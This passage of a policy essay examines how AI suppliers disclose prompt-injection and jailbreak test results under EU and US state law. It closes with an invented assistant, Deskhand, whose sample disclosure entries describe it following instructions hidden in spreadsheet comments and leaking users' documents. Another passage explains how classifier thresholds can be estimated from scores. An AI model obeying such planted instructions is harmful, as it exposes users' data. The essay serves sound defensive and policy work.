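The AI Office gets this report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The developer has to update the report if something seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, and usually also every six months for its most capable models. Each update includes a changelog. If this works as intended, the AI Office would learn about a case like that of Opus 5, where a stronger attacker made the July coding result obsolete by September, but only if the result bears on systemic risk. That condition could exclude many of the attacks that worry customers most. For example, an instruction planted in one company's mailbox may seriously harm that company without posing a risk to society as a whole.

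The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one, or safer. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards. A developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would make its safeguards less effective. The exception for safeguards would cover the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, but hardly the number of attempts the testers had. The exception for commercial information is much broader, and a developer might use it to withhold a result that is merely bad for sales.

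The code doesn't require the developer to mark or justify these removals in the public version. The AI Office has the full report and can compare the two, but a customer can't tell whether a summary is short because the testing was brief or because the developer removed much of the report.

### What authorities must keep to themselves

Article 78 requires authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they receive under the Act. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page lists the main interests they should protect, including trade secrets, public security and the integrity of legal proceedings. The duty applies to recipients of the information, so a supplier can't use it to withhold test results from the AI Office. It also doesn't stop a supplier from giving customers the same results.

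Margoni and King point out that Article 78's protection is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which allows some disclosures in the public interest. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that confidential disclosure to authorities can reconcile trade secrets with meaningful oversight. It also describes confidentiality rings, in which a court lets a small group see sensitive documents. A customer who sued its supplier after an attack might be able to read the test reports this way, but too late to help it decide whether to buy the service.

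### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future and that this may call for more legislation.

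All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks, including how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

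A system card can serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 contains far more about attacks than the law requires, but OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, which gives a single result on prompt injection, could also satisfy it. A developer doesn't have to publish how often attackers can hijack a customer's agent unless that bears on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

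Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Unlike the European code, the statute requires them to describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for it permits. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, a developer could write that it had removed the rules for flagging accounts because attackers might use them, and an investigator could later check whether that was true.

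SB 53's rule that developers must justify redactions has a large gap, because the law requires only summaries. A developer can leave an unfavourable test out of a summary without having to justify it, since an omission is not a redaction. The main safeguard is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions required by federal law. It would also have required the developer to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. Later amendments brought the law much closer to California's SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits as well as publication. The audits could help customers, depending on what the auditor examines.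 An auditor may confirm that a developer followed its own framework without finding out whether its safeguards can withstand an attack.

### Incident reports and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include software as well as devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

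This law generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a website or an API. But a coding agent that people install on their computers is a product, and the servers behind it count as part of that product if the manufacturer designed the servers' software and the agent can't work without them. The reporting duty may therefore cover a model when customers use it through an app but not when they use it through an API. Some hosted services have to report incidents under a different EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, which covers cloud providers.

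A flaw is "actively exploited" when a malicious actor has used it. Johann Rehberger's published attacks on Claude Code's auto mode would not count, because he was doing research. The duty would probably apply if a criminal used the same method against a customer.

The main deadlines differ considerably:

| Rules | First report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
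| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | National response team and ENISA; the manufacturer must also inform affected users |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services (other authorities for the 24-hour notice) |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |

Reporting duties also depend on how incidents are defined. The code counts the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. Under SB 53, the theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury or falls under another of the law's categories, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

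California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but must consider the risks to trade secrets and security (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The public can't obtain the reports through a records request (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

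Some of these rules do little for an organisation that an AI agent breaks into, as the Medicare incident shows. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August 2026. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had until 17 August at the latest to tell the AI Office. But the code sets no deadline for telling the victim, and Services Australia received its email on 10 September. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because nobody was hurt.

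### Enforcement so far

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In August 2026, it asked developers about their security practices. Customers will probably not see the answers, because the confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover them.

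These powers also apply to developers that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025. Under Article 55, a company that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

Customers may learn more from formal decisions. The Omnibus gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose supplier also developed the underlying model, and the Office must publish its decisions under these powers. Each published decision must name the company and give the main content of the decision and any penalty, with due regard for confidential information. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so they have no enforcement record. In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53's publication duties, so a customer who finds a transparency report inadequate can complain but can't sue under that law. Penalties can reach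 $1 million per violation.

### A bank buys a credit-scoring service

Suppose that a bank in the EU buys a hosted service that scores loan applicants, and that the supplier first put the service on the market in March 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027, so the service has to comply from its first day. The supplier can normally assess its own compliance without an outside body. Here is what the bank and the authority, usually the national financial supervisor, could read under the AI Act:

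| Information | Bank | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Tested and expected level of cybersecurity | Yes, though perhaps only in words | Yes |
| Known circumstances that could lower it | Yes | Yes |
| Test methods, logs and signed test reports | No | Yes |
| Full description of the security measures | No | Yes |
| Training and test data | Only a description, when appropriate | Yes, as far as its task requires |
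| Source code | No | As a last resort, after a reasoned request |

The supplier might state in the instructions that it tested the service against forged payslips and that scores are less reliable for scanned documents. The bank could then check scanned payslips by hand. It would not necessarily learn that six of the testers' 50 attempts succeeded, which is recorded in the test reports that the supplier keeps for the authority.

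The supplier also has a security reason to keep the instructions vague. For most sensitive uses, including credit scoring, it must upload them to a public EU database, where a fraudster can read the same warning about scanned documents as the bank.

If the supplier had launched the service in November 2027 instead and had not significantly changed its design since, the high-risk rules would give the bank no right to any of this, even if it signed the contract in 2029.

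The bank's position also changes if it adapts a general service to a high-risk use, for example by buying a tool for summarising documents and using it to score applicants. The law then treats the bank as the provider, and the bank has to meet the high-risk requirements itself. Under the Omnibus, the original supplier must give the bank sufficient technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing, which is much more than an ordinary customer gets. The supplier owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a careful supplier will include that prohibition in its terms.

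When the scoring service runs on another company's model, the Omnibus requires the two suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the scoring company needs. The bank is not a party to that agreement but can ask whether it covers attack tests.

Banks have a stronger right under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. If an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights of access, inspection and audit. Credit scoring could well be such a function for a lender. If so, the bank could use its audit rights to ask for the test reports that the AI Act reserves for the authority, without waiting until December 2027.

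## How much should be disclosed, and to whom?

The law leaves suppliers to decide most of what their customers learn about attacks. Several groups have proposed or adopted rules for that decision. They agree that outsiders should know how a system was tested and that nobody should publish dangerous attacks that still work. They disagree about disclosing many other details, such as the design of a filter or one system's results for a single kind of harm.

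### Open design, closed exploit details

Sidhpurwala and colleagues offer the simplest rule, "open design and closed exploit details". Under this rule, a supplier publishes the system's design, its evaluation methods, who is responsible for it and its hazards in general terms. The supplier shares red-team prompts, filter thresholds and instructions for bypassing the safeguards only with "trusted channels", a term they don't define. They argue from the history of open-source software, where openness helped people find flaws sooner and fix them faster. That argument applies only partly to models, because their flaws are harder to remove, as the earlier comparison with locks showed.

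Their own example shows how hard the rule can be to apply. In it, users of a fictional health chatbot get dangerously wrong medical advice when they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The supplier makes a guardrail more sensitive to such questions, adds a line to the system prompt and publishes a changelog entry with the date, version, hazard number and affected components. It keeps the full incident report internal.

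A customer could learn a lot from this entry, but so could an attacker, because it describes the trick. If a software company announces a flaw in its image decoder, an attacker may still need days to find it, but a one-sentence description of a jailbreak can include most of what an attacker needs to reproduce it. An attacker who reads that the trick involved celebrities might try athletes or television doctors next. The supplier could instead publish the effect (wrong medical advice) and the affected versions, and describe the trick only after variants of it have failed in a retest.

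Sidhpurwala and colleagues also want software to generate these cards from the supplier's systems, including the guardrail settings and their thresholds. Their rule is not to publish thresholds, so a supplier that automates its cards first has to label every field with its intended readers. Otherwise, the software may publish the thresholds too.

### What MLCommons published and what it kept

MLCommons had to make many such decisions when it released its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. It is a tester and not a supplier, but it explained its choices in unusual detail. Maple and colleagues divide the material as follows:

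| | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each system | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by hazard and by category of attack |
| Results for all systems together | By hazard and by category of attack | |
| Attacks | Categories | Names of the attacks, their texts and code, and which requests they were used on |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rules and error rates | Component models, prompts and thresholds |
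| Records | | Prompts, responses, human labels and scores |

The published results give attackers some useful information about which kinds of attack work more often. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, compared with only 12% to 15% for encoding tricks and several other categories. But the results are less useful to attackers because these figures are averages over eight systems, and each category covers many different attacks.

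Besides misuse, MLCommons wanted to prevent developers from training their models on the prompts or tuning them to score well with the judge. A supplier has the same reason to keep its own tests from the people who build its safeguards.

MLCommons treated every release of results as irreversible, so it judged each one by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm would be, and whether the content had any lawful use. It also considered how sophisticated attackers were likely to be, and whether their main obstacle was a lack of information or a lack of materials.

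Two hazards received the closest scrutiny. For weapons of mass destruction, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all systems, because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. Material that sexually exploits children has no lawful use, but MLCommons expects to publish results for each system in future, because child-safety experts advised that these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

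MLCommons has not yet released the results because one of its member organisations suggested that results this sensitive need a margin of error first. The benchmark couldn't provide a sound margin for any hazard. Its judge made too many mistakes and gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so a margin would have reflected chance in the sample but not the judge's uncertainty. There were also only 24 starting requests per hazard, so a single response changes a system's baseline rate by about four percentage points. For most hazards, MLCommons therefore withheld the results because they were unreliable rather than because they were dangerous.

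Publishing results only from sufficiently large tests is a sensible condition for an independent tester, but a supplier could abuse it by keeping its tests too small. A supplier should publish even a weak result with a wide uncertainty interval, since customers would otherwise not have any result.

MLCommons had planned public leaderboards with identified results for this version, and it named all eight systems. Their developers had 14 days' notice and could refuse publication only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, which none did. The authorised review has been more limited so far. Maple and colleagues give only one example, in which a member organisation examined the attack code, and a member is not fully independent.

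### What outside evaluators could see

Charnock and colleagues divide access for outside evaluators into three levels. They had tests for dangerous capabilities in mind, such as help with biological weapons, but their levels also say who should see the details of safeguards:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries, with the option to switch classifiers off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, classifier responses | All internals, including the classifiers |
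| Information on safeguards | Which ones exist, their design and measured performance | Nothing | Thresholds, sets of attack prompts, rules for staff access |
| The developer's own tests | Statements about the results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

They suggest the first level for minor updates, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the result.

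Even the first level of disclosure includes the design of the filters, which many suppliers don't publish. The paper is inconsistent about thresholds. One table puts them at the second level, and another reserves them for the third. This may matter little in practice, because if the classifier responses at the second level include scores, an evaluator can estimate the threshold by seeing which scores lead to a block. With 200 requests whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate could be accurate to within about 0.01.

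According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes details of their safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities and classifier scores. Testing time has been more limited, and two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI also told the evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such a statement reveals almost nothing to an attacker, and suppliers could give customers similar ones.

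Giving evaluators more access creates more ways for information to leak. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues propose remedies from other industries, including confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away.

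An international standard might eventually settle some of these questions. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is preparing ISO/IEC 42119-8 on how to assess systems that generate text, including by red teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. The project started on 12 September 2025, according to the German standards institute DIN. In June 2026, ISO still listed it as a new project for which a working group had prepared a draft. MLCommons joined others in contributing to it on responsible disclosure, but ISO's summary of the standard doesn't mention who should receive which results.

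None of these proposals specifies what a paying customer should get after signing a confidentiality agreement. This omission is serious because customers can often protect themselves against a flaw that the supplier can't yet fix.

### Why publish more?

One reason for disclosure is to let outsiders check developers' judgements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point out that developers grade the jailbreaks people report to them, often by unpublished criteria, and have an incentive to understate their severity. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks that yield help with weapons of mass destruction may not disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's equivalent restriction covers all findings. Barton-Cooper also reports emailing xAI about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and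 receiving only an automated reply.

Private checks of a supplier's claims by outsiders work only if the outsiders can publish their verdict. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports of jailbreaks, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer and give them a limited time to fix the problem. It would then publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

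Publication also lets customers compare suppliers. FAR.AI named the models in its leaderboard and, unlike MLCommons, gave a result for one system in one domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 for cybersecurity alone, less than half the figure for all domains together. A company choosing a model can use that result, and so can an attacker, although anyone could learn much the same by trying a few known attacks on each model. FAR.AI says some of the techniques it used take about fifteen minutes to find online. The $24 figure applies to an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so most would pay more.

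The third reason is pressure on suppliers to improve. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a minimum standard built entirely from defences that some developers already use, so no developer can claim that it is technically impossible to meet. A supplier might respond by improving only its score, but FAR.AI, like MLCommons, makes that harder by keeping some attacks private. FAR.AI's announcement came out with the first results, so it contains no evidence of whether the pressure works.

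### Why publish less?

Maple and colleagues note that nobody can centrally patch a model with openly available weights, so people who downloaded a vulnerable copy may keep using it for years. A published attack remains useful to attackers for as long as those copies are in use. Publishing an attack that works on several companies' models also endangers the customers of suppliers who had no say in the decision.

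Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak is unsafe until the developer has fixed it. But they argue that current confidentiality agreements also stop warnings from reaching those who need them, because it is unclear whether a researcher who reports a flaw to one developer may tell another. I think they are right that when a jailbreak can work on other companies' models, that is a reason to tell more companies privately, even if it is also a reason to delay telling the public. When a flaw can't be fixed, customers have the most to gain from a warning, since nobody else can protect them.

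The possibility of severe harm is the best argument for caution. A supplier can always publish details later, but it can't take them back once they are out. If the worst outcome is mass death, even a small chance of contributing to it may outweigh a real benefit to customers.

But this argument applies to particular facts, not to whole subjects. For example, publishing the number of attempts in a biological-weapons test does not help an attacker with the biology. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as when someone empties a customer's mailbox while the supplier keeps a known flaw secret.

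Suppliers' current rules don't follow severity closely either. Anthropic's channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the closed programme for weapons to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly caused access to Fable 5 to be suspended over its cybersecurity capabilities. The open channel suggests that a company can allow publication after a delay even for dangerous capabilities.

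### A test for a single detail

Most of these disagreements become easier to resolve if a supplier considers one detail at a time. Five questions seem to me to cover what matters:

1. Would it change a customer's decision? If a customer might switch off a feature, add a check or choose another service because of it, the customer needs some version of it. If not, it may still be useful to an auditor.
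2. Could an attacker learn it cheaply anyway? A supplier can measure this by giving testers an ordinary customer account and recording how long they take to find out. If they need an afternoon, secrecy achieves very little.
3. Can the supplier fix the flaw? If so, it can keep the detail confidential until the fix works, with a deadline. If not, waiting for a fix is no reason for delay.
4. Does it transfer to other systems? If so, the other suppliers should hear about it before the public does.
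5. How bad is the worst realistic use? The worse it is, the more certain the supplier should be about its other answers before it publishes.

The first two questions settle most cases. Details that customers need should be public if attackers can easily find them, and shared under a confidentiality agreement if attackers would struggle to find them. Details that matter only for checking the supplier's claims should go to auditors and authorities. A supplier should withhold a detail from all outsiders only if auditors can do their job without it.

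Confidentiality agreements with customers offer limited protection. Suppose a service has 2,000 customers and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking a document in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, over the year, and about 39% over 90 days. An attacker could also become a customer. The supplier should therefore share only what customers can use immediately and what it could tolerate becoming public within months.

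### An invented example

Deskhand is an invented assistant that reads a company's email and documents, summarises them and drafts replies. Its supplier runs it on another company's language model. Here is how the supplier might divide the main details:

| Detail | Who gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rates for email, documents and web links | Public | Customers decide which of these to connect. An attacker with an account can find the weakest by trying |
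| Types of safeguard | Public | Customers need to know what to add, and attackers would guess most of them |
| Actions that need a person's approval | Public | Any user can see them |
| Main model and fallback model | Public | Customers can look up results and flaws for both |
| Fixed flaws, and how long each fix took | Public | Customers can compare suppliers, and little is left to exploit |
| Success rates with each safeguard switched off | Customers | Some may want to switch one off, but the figures show attackers which one to defeat first |
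| Unfixed flaws: effect, affected versions and workaround | Customers | They can protect themselves now, while attackers would still have to find the flaw |
| Classifier thresholds | Auditors and authorities | No customer decision depends on the exact number, and an attacker could stay just below it |
| Rules for flagging accounts | Auditors and authorities | An attacker would otherwise lose accounts finding them out |
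| Attack texts that still work | Auditors and authorities | They need the texts to repeat the tests, but an attacker could use them immediately |
| Location of decoy files that raise an alarm when opened | No one outside | An auditor can test the alarm with a new decoy |
| Passwords and encryption keys | No one outside | An auditor can check how the supplier protects them without seeing them |

Some details have to be disclosed only in part. For example, a customer may want to make a classifier stricter. The supplier can offer three settings and publish how many attacks each one misses and how much legitimate work it blocks, while keeping the numerical thresholds confidential.

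Working attack texts should also go to the developer of the underlying model, the only company that can retrain it. If an attack could help someone kill many people, the supplier might let auditors run it on the supplier's machines without giving them a copy.

Small customers may never sign a confidentiality agreement. For them, the supplier can switch off a vulnerable feature by default and say that it did so for security reasons. If an attacker has reached customers' data, the supplier should give those customers a full notice without requiring them to sign anything.

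The supplier should also list on the public page the kinds of information it has withheld, why it withheld them and who can see them, much as California requires for redactions. Readers can then distinguish between details the supplier kept confidential and tests it never ran.

The first sample entry is public. It includes the facts that a customer needs to interpret a success rate:

| Field | Public entry: attacks through incoming email |
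|---|---|
| Service | Deskhand 4.2 with default settings and all safeguards on |
| Dates | Tested 5–23 October 2026, published 2 November 2026 |
| Testers | An outside security firm, paid by the supplier |
| Attackers | People and software that adapted to the safeguards. They knew the types of safeguard but not the thresholds, and practised on their own account |
| Instructions | Two pages, without worked examples. The goal was to make Deskhand send a marked document outside the company |
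| Success within 10 attempts | 3 of 100 scenarios (95% interval: 0.6% to 8.5%) |
| Success within 100 attempts | 9 of 100 scenarios (95% interval: 4% to 16%) |
| Success per attempt | 41 of 10,000 attempts (0.41%) |
| Safeguards off | 38 of 100 scenarios within 100 attempts |
| Judge | A program checked whether the marked document had left. It made no errors in 200 cases that people checked |
| Legitimate work blocked | 60 of 5,000 ordinary tasks (1.2%) |
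| Advice | Require a person's approval for any message that leaves the company |
| Withheld | Attack texts and thresholds, which the auditor has |
| Expires | 31 January 2027, or earlier if the model, the email safeguards or the default settings change, or if a new test finds a success rate above 16% within 100 attempts |

A law firm that reads this would probably not let Deskhand message outsiders on its own, but a company that uses Deskhand only to sort newsletters might accept the risk.

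The entry can also expire early, because 90 days may be too long. Anthropic's July coding result for Opus 5 lasted less than six weeks. An expired entry should stay on the page, marked as out of date and linked to the newer result.

The second entry goes to customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. It describes a flaw that the supplier has only partly fixed:

| Field | Confidential entry: flaw DH-2026-014 |
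|---|---|
| Flaw | Deskhand sometimes follows instructions hidden in spreadsheet comments |
| Effect | It may copy passages from the user's other documents into a summary that more people can read |
| Affected versions | 4.0 to 4.2, if Deskhand is allowed to read comments |
| Dates | Found 9 November 2026, partly fixed 12 November, customers informed 13 November |
| Before the partial fix | Worked with 14 of 20 test spreadsheets and in 46 of 200 runs (23%) |
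| After the partial fix | Worked with 5 of 20 spreadsheets (95% interval: 9% to 49%) and in 9 of 200 runs (4.5%) |
| Workaround | Turn off comment reading. Deskhand will then ignore all spreadsheet comments |
| Other systems | The attack also works on the underlying model alone. The supplier informed its developer on 10 November |
| Customers may share this with | Their auditors, insurers and regulators |
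| Withheld | The wording and position of the instructions, which the auditor and the model's developer have |
| Confidential until | 11 February 2027, or earlier if a fix passes the retest: no successes with 60 new spreadsheets, ten tries each |

The partial fix cut the share of successful attack runs by about four fifths, but a quarter of the attack spreadsheets still worked at least once. Customers who receive spreadsheets from strangers should turn comment reading off, though those whose spreadsheets all come from their own staff could reasonably leave it on.

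If the fix passes the retest, attackers could still succeed with up to about 5% of similar spreadsheets within ten tries. The supplier would then publish the effect, the dates and the success rates, including this remaining uncertainty. It would keep the attack text restricted for longer, because the text might still work on other services that use the same model.

If there is still no fix on 11 February, the supplier should publish the effect and the workaround. By then, some attackers may have learned of the flaw from one of the 2,000 customers, while customers who never signed an agreement would still not know about it. An extension might be justified if a fix is only weeks away, but the auditor should decide, since the supplier has an interest in delay.
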